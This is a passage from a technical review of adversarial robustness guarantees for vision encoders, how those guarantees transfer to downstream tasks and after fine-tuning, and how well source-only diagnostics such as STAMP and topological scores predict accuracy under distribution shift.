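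This inequality covers only the n images used to compute the AS score. To extend it to the whole population of images, Nern and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the gap for the population is at most the bound above plus

M √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n),

where M is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this adds about 0.014 × M. The images must be independent draws from the population, and they shouldn't be the ones used to fit W.

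### When the prediction can't change

Suppose that the classifier predicts class y. Its lead over another class j is (W_y − W_j) · g(x), and an input change can reduce this lead by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the movement of the representation. No allowed change can therefore alter the prediction if, for every other class j,

(f(x)_y − f(x)_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖ ≥ max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖.

The left side is the normalised margin, which is the distance from the representation to the boundary between the two classes. The condition therefore requires that the representation can't reach the nearest boundary. An earlier version of this work, *How Adversarial Robustness Transfers from Pre-training to Downstream Tasks* (Nern and Sharma, 2022), divided by 2‖W‖ instead, where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch a vector. Since 2‖W‖ is never smaller than ‖W_y − W_j‖, the newer condition covers at least as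 many images.

The linear encoder from earlier multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, so an input change of length 0.1 moves its representation by at most 0.3. Suppose that two classes meet where the first coordinate of the representation is 0. A representation at (0.45, 0) is more than 0.3 from that boundary, so no such change can alter its prediction. A representation at (0.2, 0) is close enough for an attack of the same size to push it across the boundary.

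An image that fails the condition may still be safe. Now suppose that the classes meet where the second coordinate is 0. A representation at (0, 0.2) fails the condition, since 0.2 is less than 0.3, but no attack could succeed, because the second coordinate can move by only 0.05.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, describes a similar certificate for whole classifiers. If the Lipschitz constant of the class scores is known, running the model once on an image gives a distance of that image within which the prediction can't change. The hard part is building networks with both a known constant and a distance large enough to be useful.

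Nern and colleagues use the movement around each image instead, which can be much smaller than a global constant would allow. But their search gives only a lower bound on that movement, so the resulting AS score doesn't certify anything.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, get a real certificate by changing the encoder. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and average the representations, each scaled to length 1. Let S = (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean representations. For any change of Euclidean length up to ε, the cosine similarity between the averaged representation of the changed image and the original representation of the clean image is at least

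2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If c is 0.9 and ε is half of σ, the similarity can't fall below about 0.75. The certificate extends to predictions based on cosine similarity, such as CLIP's zero-shot classification. It applies only to the smoothed encoder, which has to process many noisy copies of every image.

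### Why a low score is not enough

The bound on the loss depends on the product L(W) × AS, not on the AS score alone. This product avoids the scale problem, but a developer who doesn't yet have W can't compute it. Users can partly control the product by penalising large weights when they fit the head. Nern and colleagues found that this made more of the encoder's robustness carry over to the downstream task.

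A very low AS score, like a very low modulus of continuity, can also mean that the network has learned almost nothing. The theorems limit the harm from small changes, but the classifier may have been wrong to begin with.

An encoder can also place images with different labels so close together that a classifier has little room to separate them. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of frozen encoders for medical images, quantifies this for representations of length 1. If the representations of two images with opposite labels have cosine similarity c, no linear head can give both images a normalised margin above ½√(2 − 2c). For a similarity of 0.98, the limit is 0.1. If small input changes can move both representations by 0.15, Nern and colleagues' condition must fail for at least one of the images, whichever linear head the user fits.

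Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, proved a related bound that avoids the scale problem. Their encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over representations. They measure movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which doesn't change if someone rescales all the representations. If the loss never exceeds M, then

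adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + (M/√2) √K,

where K is the average over images of the largest KL divergence that an allowed change can cause. For instance, if M is 3 and K is 0.02, an attack can raise the loss by at most 0.3 above the clean loss used in training.

K can be computed without labels, so Nguyen and colleagues reduced it during pretraining. They pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 without labels, then fitted classifiers to the same images by ordinary training. When attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255, accuracy was 0.6% with a standard encoder and 42.6% with theirs. Their encoder lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 91.3% to 82.3%.

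They assume that the downstream inputs have the same distribution as the pretraining inputs and that only the labelling task is new, so they don't cover a move from web photographs to X-rays. Nern and colleagues' theorems don't need this assumption, but only because they use a score computed on the downstream images.

Stronger results are possible if the downstream tasks resemble those used in pretraining. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial pretraining on one family of tasks, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robustness across that family, even though the examples in its input are clean. Standard pretraining can't achieve this, no matter how many tasks it includes.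 The result requires the developer to know the family in advance, and the developer of a general-purpose encoder doesn't.

### How tight are the guarantees?

Nern and colleagues tested two encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained, one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet. They fitted linear probes for three tasks, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene).

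In the table, robust accuracy is the percentage of images that the probe still classifies correctly under attack. The "rescaled loss gap" is the adversarial loss minus the clean loss, divided by 2 × L(W), so under the theorem it cannot exceed the AS score. The last column gives the percentage of images that met the condition for an unchanged prediction.

| Encoder | Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rescaled loss gap | AS score | Met the condition |
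|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 56.2 | 0.09 | 2.11 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 | 56.8 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92 | 16 | 1.1 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87 | 0 | 2.3 | 53.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 | 85.3 | 0.05 | 2.75 | 56.2 |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder but only 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so results are comparable only across tasks that use the same encoder. For example, the ImageNet encoder's 85.3% on Intel Image doesn't show that it is more robust than the CIFAR-100 encoder.

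The bound held in every case, but it was about 12 to 55 times larger than the actual rise in loss. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, L(W) was 4.4 and the AS score was 0.98, so the theorem allowed the loss to rise by up to 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6. It rose by 0.73. A classifier that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that makes the classifier far worse than guessing.

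The bound is loose partly because it combines worst cases that may not occur together. For example, the change that moves the representation furthest may not push it towards a wrong class. The constant 2 is also pessimistic, because the loss is that sensitive only when the model gives the correct class almost no probability.

Nern and colleagues also checked the bound on regression tasks, using the pictures of simple shapes mentioned earlier. They compared an untrained network, one trained to predict a shape's orientation, and one adversarially trained to do so. For each network, they fitted linear heads to predict scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Because all four tasks used the same images, they shared one AS score per network and type of attack. The bound held in all 24 comparisons and was at least seven times the actual loss gap. The adversarially trained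 network had a much lower AS score than the ordinarily trained one (2.29 against 23.80 for L∞-bounded attacks) and much smaller loss gaps.

The condition for an unchanged prediction was more useful because it applies to individual images. Every image that met it kept its prediction under attack, but many robust images did not meet it. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, 13.4% of images met the condition, while 42.2% were classified correctly under attack.

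Nern and colleagues suggest that most images that meet the condition can withstand attacks of twice the size. Their evidence is that robust accuracy at twice the size (18.4% on CIFAR-10) exceeded the share of images that met the condition. This compares only totals, so it doesn't show that the images that met the condition also withstood the larger attacks.

### Can the AS score predict robustness?

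Even when the bound is loose, the AS score in it can be a useful predictor of robust accuracy. The ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy was highest on Intel Image, much lower on CIFAR-10 and zero on Fashion-MNIST, which is the order expected from the AS scores. Clean accuracy was about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on Intel Image, so a user who looked only at clean accuracy would have thought the encoder equally suitable for both.

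Small differences in the score were less informative. For the CIFAR-100 encoder, the score on Fashion-MNIST was twice that on CIFAR-10, but the Fashion-MNIST probe kept a larger share of its accuracy under attack. With only three downstream tasks per encoder, the evidence supports using the score to detect large failures but not to rank similar tasks.

The enlarged CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier give the same impression. The researchers fitted probes on the ImageNet encoder at three image sizes.

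| Size after enlargement | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% |

Enlargement explains part of the problem, but even at the smallest size the score was over six times the encoder's 1.27 on ImageNet. The table also shows that the score is a poor measure of harm. It fell by only a fifth from the largest size to the middle one, while robust accuracy more than tripled. At the smallest size the score was lower still, but robust accuracy also fell because the probe was less accurate to begin with.

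In another experiment, Nern and colleagues added noise or blur to CIFAR-100 images and fitted new probes to the altered images, using the encoder pretrained on the clean images.

| Images | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.835 | 67.3% | 46.8% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.892 | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.949 | 63.6% | 40.9% |
| Mild zoom blur | 1.001 | 65.4% | 41.2% |
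| Strong zoom blur | 1.195 | 63.9% | 35.5% |

"Clean accuracy" here means accuracy on the noisy or blurred images before any attack. As either alteration became stronger, the score rose and robust accuracy fell. Strong noise and strong blur lowered clean accuracy by almost the same amount, but the score rose about three times as much for blur. The score tracked vulnerability to attack rather than the accuracy lost to the alteration itself. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of altered images, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe would perform on noise that was absent from its training.

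### Which shifts does the guarantee cover?

The theorem compares the loss on a dataset before and after small changes to the data. Suppose a probe has a clean loss of 0.3 at the hospital where a user trained it and 1.5 at a new hospital. A low AS score on the new hospital's images limits how far small changes could raise the loss above 1.5, but it doesn't limit the rise from 0.3 to 1.5. The shift causes that rise, and a developer worried about distribution shift usually wants to know its size.

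The guarantee does hold for shifts that move each input by at most ε and keep its label. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) proves that a classifier's error rate under attack equals its highest error rate under any such shift. A small rise in adversarial loss therefore means a small rise under all of them. But this class of shifts is narrow: if ε is 1/255 per pixel, it excludes even brightening every pixel by 2/255, and a different patient's X-ray is much further away.

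Zhu and colleagues also give a result in the other direction. It uses mutual information, which measures how much a representation reveals about its input. Let I be the smallest mutual information that remains under any of these small shifts. If k classes are equally common, then every classifier built on the representation, linear or not, has an error rate under attack of at least

1 − (I + ln 2) / ln k.

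A representation that loses too much information under small changes can't support a robust classifier. For example, with ten classes and I = 1, at least 26.5% of images are vulnerable. A high AS score isn't proof that a representation loses too much information, because a representation can move a long way without losing information.

The AS score can reveal a larger shift only if someone computes it on unlabelled images from the new data, as Nern and colleagues did. The theorem doesn't show that a score computed on one set of images applies to another.

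### Fine-tuning changes the score

Both theorems also hold after fine-tuning if the user recomputes the movement with the new encoder. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the AS score of the resulting encoder in parentheses. The AS scores in the linear-probe column are the ones a user could have known in advance.

| Encoder | Downstream task | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
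|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 (0.98) | 3.9 (8.93) | 1.4 (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 (2.11) | 40 (6.68) | 36 (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8 (1.05) | 7.5 (6.86) | 27.1 (3.02) |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 (15.7) | 38.4 (12.6) | 44.5 (9.8) |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0 (53.2) | 63.5 (9.0) | 73.9 (5.1) |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3 (2.7) | 85.8 (3.8) | 85.9 (3.9) |

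The earlier scores didn't predict robustness after fine-tuning. The CIFAR-100 encoder had a reassuring score of 0.98 on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning cut robust accuracy to 3.9%. The ImageNet encoder had the worst score of all on Fashion-MNIST, yet robust accuracy rose from 0% with probing alone to 73.9% when probing was followed by fine-tuning.

Scores recomputed after fine-tuning fit the results better. In five of the six rows, the method with the lowest score has the highest robust accuracy, and in the sixth all three methods perform about equally. A hospital that fine-tunes an encoder should therefore measure sensitivity again on its own images.

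Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before transfer may be a sign that fine-tuning will preserve more robustness than a probe. This is plausible, but the evidence is confounded because the attack size differed between encoders. Both clear examples come from the ImageNet encoder, with attacks of 1/255, while fine-tuning did badly only with the CIFAR-100 encoder, with attacks of 8/255. Ordinary fine-tuning may cope with the smaller attacks but not the larger ones.

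Robustness also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to fine-tune a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images, and tracked the results during training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. All these models started from the same encoder, so a score measured before fine-tuning could not have distinguished them.

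They also fine-tuned models on one visual style, such as sketches, and tested them on others. They found no trade-off in this case, and accuracy on the new styles closely tracked ordinary accuracy. If adversarial robustness can fall while accuracy on new styles holds steady, measuring the first may tell us little about the second.

### Robustness transfer in self-supervised encoders

Nern and colleagues tested only two large encoders, both adversarially trained. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight encoders that had ordinary training. Seven were trained on ImageNet without labels and one with labels, and all used the ResNet50 architecture in the main comparison. They measured how much accuracy each encoder lost under attack on ImageNet and whether the same encoders lost the most on other data sets,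 but they didn't compute AS scores.

With linear probes, the rank correlation between the two losses averaged 0.93 over all the attacks. MoCo v3, for instance, fell from 74.6% to 40.5% on ImageNet and from 80.5% to 40.3% on the other tasks. The encoder trained with labels fell from 76.1% to 34.5% on ImageNet and from 74.6% to 31.2% on the other tasks. This covers only eight encoders, but it suggests that relative robustness often carries over to other tasks when the encoder is frozen, even without adversarial training.

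After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks that compute a separate change for each image, the kind that the AS score uses. It was still 0.88 for universal attacks, which add one pattern to every image. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that weakness to universal attacks survives fine-tuning because it is more deeply built into an encoder.

Fine-tuning also made these encoders less vulnerable on average. Attacks on individual images removed 49% of their accuracy, compared with 60% for linear probes. In Nern and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the CIFAR-100 encoder. One explanation is that fine-tuning can overwrite both the robustness of an encoder trained adversarially and the fragility of one that wasn't. This is hard to confirm because the attack sizes differed.

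The head matters too, as the factor L(W) in the theorem would suggest. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much a one-step attack changed the direction of the class scores relative to how much it changed the direction of the representation. On CIFAR-10, a probe on the SwAV encoder had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while a probe on SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. The label-trained encoder fits this pattern less well, because its ratio was higher than SimCLR's, at 1.8, but its loss was the smallest, at 53%.

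For segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, Çağatan and colleagues used a multi-layer network as the head on top of each frozen encoder. They found no strong correlation between robustness on segmentation and robustness on ImageNet, and on one benchmark attacks removed about three-quarters of every model's score. The theorems assume a linear head, so they give no guarantee for such a model even if its encoder has a low AS score.

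## How well do source-only diagnostics predict accuracy under shift?

A source-only diagnostic is useful to a developer if models that score better on it are also more accurate after the shift. Researchers usually test this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the diagnostic ranks the models correctly and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. Several diagnostics have reached correlations above 0.8, but ordinary performance on source data often predicts accuracy about as well. Low sensitivity alone has been a poor predictor of accuracy under shift.

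### Variation within and between patients

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare how much a classifier's output changes between images with the same meaning and between unrelated images. For chest X-rays, they pair images of the same patient from different visits, which requires no diagnoses. For ImageNet, they pair images of the same class. If f(x) is the vector of probabilities that the classifier gives for image x, then

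SV = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over pairs from the same patient or class,

AV = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over pairs from different patients or classes,

STAMP = 1 − SV / AV.

The STAMP score is 0 if a model's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient differ as much as its outputs for X-rays of two different patients, and it approaches 1 if the outputs for the same patient hardly differ. STAMP therefore measures sensitivity, corrected for scale. Its perturbations are real changes, such as a new posture or scanner setting, which alter far more of the image than the bounded pixel changes used for the AS score.

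When the two images in a pair are drawn independently from the same class, the average squared distance between their outputs is twice the variance within the class. SV / AV then estimates the share of the output's variance that lies within classes, and STAMP estimates the share that lies between classes. Mahbub and Biswas acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't cover repeated X-rays of one patient, which aren't independent.

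### Results on X-rays and photographs

The X-ray study covered 44 classifiers, 31 of them fine-tuned on NIH images. Most of the others were linear probes on frozen encoders such as CLIP. Mahbub and Biswas computed each score from 2,000 pairs of each kind, all from NIH data, which took about 12 seconds per model. The table gives the rank correlations of AUROC on the target data with STAMP and with AUROC on labelled NIH images.

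| Target data | STAMP | AUROC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

A developer with labelled NIH images would therefore have ranked the models slightly better by ordinary testing. Both measures did badly on RSNA, which consists of NIH images that experts relabelled for pneumonia. STAMP's correlation there rose to 0.663 when Mahbub and Biswas used only the pneumonia output, but a developer can do this only after learning which disease matters.

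STAMP seems to add predictive information beyond source AUROC. Among models with similar NIH AUROC, its rank correlation with performance on VinDr was still 0.545. How much it adds is uncertain, because the paper reports different figures for how well STAMP predicts departures from the usual trend between source and target performance: 0.41 to 0.51 in the main text and 0.66 to 0.75 in the appendix.

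The mix of models could also inflate the correlation. All 31 fine-tuned models had higher STAMP scores than the eight probes on self-supervised and image–text encoders. Mahbub and Biswas attribute this to the training objective, but fine-tuning also adapted all the models' weights to X-rays, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Still, they report a correlation of 0.82 among the 31 fine-tuned models alone, so the difference between the groups can't fully explain the correlation.

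The correlations were higher on photographs. For 27 ImageNet classifiers, they ranged from 0.905 on ImageNet-C to 0.984 on ObjectNet. The other three shifts were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and Dollar Street, a set of photographs from households with different incomes. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.662 to 0.949.

The ImageNet version of STAMP is closely related to source accuracy. Suppose a classifier always gives one class a probability of 1, is right 80% of the time in every class, and scatters its errors. Two images of the same class get the same output only if the classifier is right about both, which happens 64% of the time, so its STAMP score is about 0.64, the square of its source accuracy. Real classifiers spread their probabilities across classes, so STAMP gives some information beyond accuracy. The ImageNet version needs class labels to form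 the pairs, so the developer of an encoder without a task can't use it.

### Stability alone did not predict performance

A model gets a better STAMP score for responding consistently to the same patient and for responding differently to different patients. Mahbub and Biswas tested the two parts separately on 40 of the X-ray models.

| Score | Rank correlation with AUROC on VinDr |
|---|---|
| Low variation within patients (−SV) | −0.19 |
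| High variation between patients (AV) | 0.64 |
| Both combined (STAMP) | 0.89 |

The combined figure is higher than the headline 0.855 because the headline figure covers all 44 models. The correlation of −0.19 is too small to distinguish from zero with 40 models (p = 0.24), so there is no evidence that models with steadier outputs did better in Vietnam. This is the most important result here for sensitivity measures.

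A measure of stability alone, for example, would have ranked the CLIP probe above ConvNeXt-B, a fine-tuned network, because the probe's output changed less than half as much between X-rays of the same patient (SV of 0.0024 against 0.0051). But the probe's output also barely changed between patients (AV of 0.0064 against 0.0264). Its STAMP score was 0.63, while ConvNeXt-B had the highest of all the models, at 0.81.

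Another network, ResNet50-SE, had the lowest within-patient variation of the 31 fine-tuned models. This gave it a good STAMP score, but its rank on VinDr differed from its STAMP rank by 21 places. Mahbub and Biswas think its stability was specific to the NIH images.

Other sensitivity measures in the study had mixed results. Instability in a model's representation correlated with target performance at −0.19 on average. Across 35 models, the ratio of output changes under artificial alterations to output changes between random pairs correlated with AUROC on VinDr at −0.39. However, STAMP worked nearly as well with rotated copies of an image as with repeat visits, averaging 0.709 over the four target sets. That test covered only 31 models, but it suggests that a developer without repeat X-rays could use altered copies if the score also includes variation between patients.

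Mahbub and Biswas also estimated each model's Lipschitz sensitivity and compared it with its STAMP score. The correlation was 0.24 among convolutional networks and 0.18 among transformers and other modern architectures, and neither was statistically significant. Across all models, the correlation was 0.55, so the more sensitive models tended to have better STAMP scores. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because they didn't correlate the Lipschitz estimates with target performance.

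### What STAMP's error bound assumes

Mahbub and Biswas also derive a bound on error after a shift. Its main assumptions are:

- The correct label for a given image doesn't change, which rules out concept shift.
- The source and target distributions are at most a distance d apart. This distance measures how far images would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant L.
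- Error rises with the variation within a class and falls as the gap between classes widens.
- The direction that separates two neighbouring classes on the source still separates them on the target.

If γ is the average gap between neighbouring classes, the average error is then roughly at most

4 × (1 − STAMP) / STAMP + 2Ld / γ.

The first term depends on the score and the second on the shift. A source-only developer doesn't know d, so they can't calculate the second term. The first term is also too large to be useful. For ConvNeXt-B, the best X-ray model, it allows an error rate of 97% even with no shift, and for 41 of the 44 models it is over 100%.

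The fourth assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, because STAMP measures how variation within groups compares with variation between them. The proof also requires a classifier's probabilities to sum to 1, but the X-ray models assign a separate probability to each of 14 findings. The evidence for STAMP therefore comes from the experiments.

### Can the shape of a representation predict accuracy?

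Other source-only diagnostics describe how a model arranges images instead of how far it moves them. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, build a graph for each class, linking two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the representation. They then compute two quantities:

- "Torsion" is the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. It summarises how complex the graph is as a whole.
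- Curvature compares the distance between two linked images with the distance between their neighbourhoods. It is positive if the neighbourhoods are closer together than the images.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, had a rank correlation of −0.88 with torsion and 0.68 with curvature. Accuracy correlated more strongly with two simpler statistics, the length of the representation vectors (−0.91) and their anisotropy (0.93), which measures how unevenly the vectors spread over different directions.

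In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) add measures of loops and gaps in the graphs. They learn weights for these measures without target data, by requiring the score to stay about the same when they rotate the representations and to get worse when they shuffle the labels or features. Lower scores are meant to indicate better models. The score's correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was −0.945, compared with −0.913 for torsion alone.

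These figures are less impressive than they look because they come from 21 checkpoints, or saved versions, of one network during a single training run. As a network trains, its accuracy rises and its geometry changes steadily, so almost any geometric measure will correlate with accuracy. TopoGeoScore selected the most accurate checkpoint on CIFAR-10.1, but this was the last one, so training to the end and keeping the final checkpoint would have given the same result.

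Hazratian and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a separate experiment on classifying scientific papers, where the test papers come from later years. One topological measure had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, but this fell to −0.29 after they controlled for the stage of training and for validation accuracy. For another measure, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.37.

The evidence across different models is limited. For five versions of ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, Hazratian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between torsion and accuracy. If the reported sign is correct, the versions with higher torsion tended to be more accurate, which is the reverse of the CIFAR result.

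The earlier study also contains an inconsistency. Hazratian and Zia tested the CIFAR-10 checkpoints on Tiny-ImageNet-C as well. Selecting by a score computed only from source data should give the same checkpoint whatever the target, but selecting by torsion gave the one from epoch 199 for CIFAR and the one from epoch 20 for Tiny-ImageNet-C, so something other than the target data must have differed between the two tests. The second study is not an independent replication, since two of its three authors wrote the earlier one and several of the selection results are identical.

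### The type of input change matters

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, tested sensitivity to large changes that leave an image recognisable. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. The researchers therefore kept the phases of one image and gradually replaced its amplitudes a₀ with those of another image, a₁:

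a(λ) = (1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁, with λ rising from 0 to 1 in 100 steps.

They recorded how soon the model's prediction changed and how erratically its class probabilities varied along the way. Both measures use only source images.

They applied these measures to 33 CLIP models, made by blending the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned versions in different proportions. The measures strongly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, often with an R² of 0.9 or more, and did better than ordinary ImageNet accuracy. But the 33 models came from only three architectures, and neighbouring blends are nearly the same model, so they provide much less evidence than 33 separately trained encoders would.

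The results were weaker for CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights removed. The Fourier measures sometimes predicted accuracy, but they explained little of its variation under high-frequency corruptions such as Gaussian noise. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to tiny pixel changes in all directions. It was rarely a good predictor, although a lower norm went with higher accuracy for one family of weight-removal methods under corruptions such as blur. No measure was consistently best, and even source accuracy failed to predict accuracy under some corruptions.

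The Jacobian norm is more like the AS score than the Fourier measures are, although it averages over directions and uses the outputs instead of the representation. Its poor results are a further reason to doubt that sensitivity to tiny changes predicts accuracy under larger shifts. The CLIP results suggest that larger changes can be more informative if they resemble what varies in the target data.

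Sensitivity also depends on the layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, compared training and test images from the same group, such as blond men in CelebA. If D(A, B) is the average squared distance between representations in sets A and B at one layer, their score is

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|.

For example, if the average squared distance is 4 between training images and 5 between training and test images, the score is 0.25. The score requires test images and their group labels, so it isn't a source-only diagnostic.

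Uselis and Oh found that for minority groups in CelebA, the last layer before the classifier was more sensitive than earlier layers. Linear classifiers trained only on source data also did better on earlier layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% with the last layer to 82.0% with the best earlier layer on CelebA, and from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds. However, they used shifted validation data to choose the layer.

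The two sets contain the same kind of person, so the high score may reflect memorisation of the training images more than a shift between groups. Either way, measuring only an encoder's final representation can miss more stable features in earlier layers.

### What unlabelled target data adds

With unlabelled images from the target, a developer can use methods that respond to the actual shift. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 target sets with 1,444 trained models. Four did best overall:

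- Confidence threshold, the method of Garg and colleagues described earlier, predicts accuracy from the share of target examples on which the model is confident.
- Agreement measures how often different models make the same prediction.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when a target image is altered.
- COTT compares the predicted labels on the target with the true labels on source data.

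The table gives rank correlations between each method's scores and the models' actual accuracy. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest severity only.

| Target data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
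| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The methods worked well for corruptions and several natural shifts, but poorly for new wildlife cameras and subpopulation shift. Neighbourhood invariance, the method closest to a sensitivity measure, measures how stable a model's predictions are across altered copies of an input. Models with more stable predictions were usually more accurate on ObjectNet, but usually less accurate on the worst group in CheXpert. A likely reason for the CheXpert result is that a model relying on a misleading cue gives the same wrong answer for every altered copy.

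The subpopulation tests are unusually hard. Their target data contain only the worst group, whose members all have the same correct label. COTT assumes that label frequencies change little, so its failure there is unsurprising. The other methods did better when Yu, Li and colleagues tested them on single classes from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Those tests also had only one label each, but no strong spurious correlation, which suggests that the spurious correlation was the main problem for the other methods. The estimates are rough because each subpopulation set had only 30 models and the CelebA test set had only 180 images.

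The benchmark doesn't include source accuracy as a baseline, so its results can't be used to determine how much the target images improved the predictions. On ImageNetV2, a correlation of 0.99 is unimpressive because ImageNet accuracy alone already predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

Using target data also didn't guarantee better rankings in the X-ray study. Mahbub and Biswas report an average correlation of 0.380 for the confidence threshold, far below STAMP's 0.715. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the confidence method predicts accuracy while the study measured AUROC, and a model can rank patients well even if its confidence is badly calibrated.

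### Ranking models is easier than estimating accuracy

A diagnostic can rank models correctly without predicting their accuracy. Suppose three models have accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80% at one hospital and 60%, 55% and 50% at another. A source-only score that puts them in the right order has a rank correlation of 1 with accuracy at both hospitals. A developer could use it to choose the best model, but not to find out that this model is wrong 40% of the time at the second hospital.

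On CIFAR-10-C, TopoGeoScore's correlation with accuracy was between −0.86 and −0.96 at any one severity, but it weakened to −0.64 when Hazratian and colleagues pooled all five severities. The score uses only source data, so each checkpoint has the same score at every severity, while the checkpoint's accuracy falls as the corruption gets stronger.

Some scores don't apply to a single model. Hazratian and Zia's combined score first subtracts the average over all checkpoints in a training run, so a checkpoint's score depends on which others are in the comparison. They intend it only for ranking checkpoints within a run, so a developer with one released encoder and no other checkpoints could not use it.

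The confidence threshold and a few other methods that use target data estimate accuracy itself. Many methods produce only a relative score, so ODP-Bench scores them all by rank correlation. ODP-Bench also shows that a good linear fit can be misleading. In one test, a method's scores had an R² of 0.88 with accuracy but a rank correlation of −0.91, because higher scores consistently went with lower accuracy.

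Even a good overall ranking may not identify the best model. On one test with new backgrounds, the confidence threshold had a rank correlation of 0.95 across all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. STAMP may have a similar problem with its fine-tuned X-ray models. Their scores all lie between 0.754 and 0.805, and the 95% confidence interval for a single score is about half as wide as that range, so the scores can probably separate good models from poor ones but not the best from the second best.

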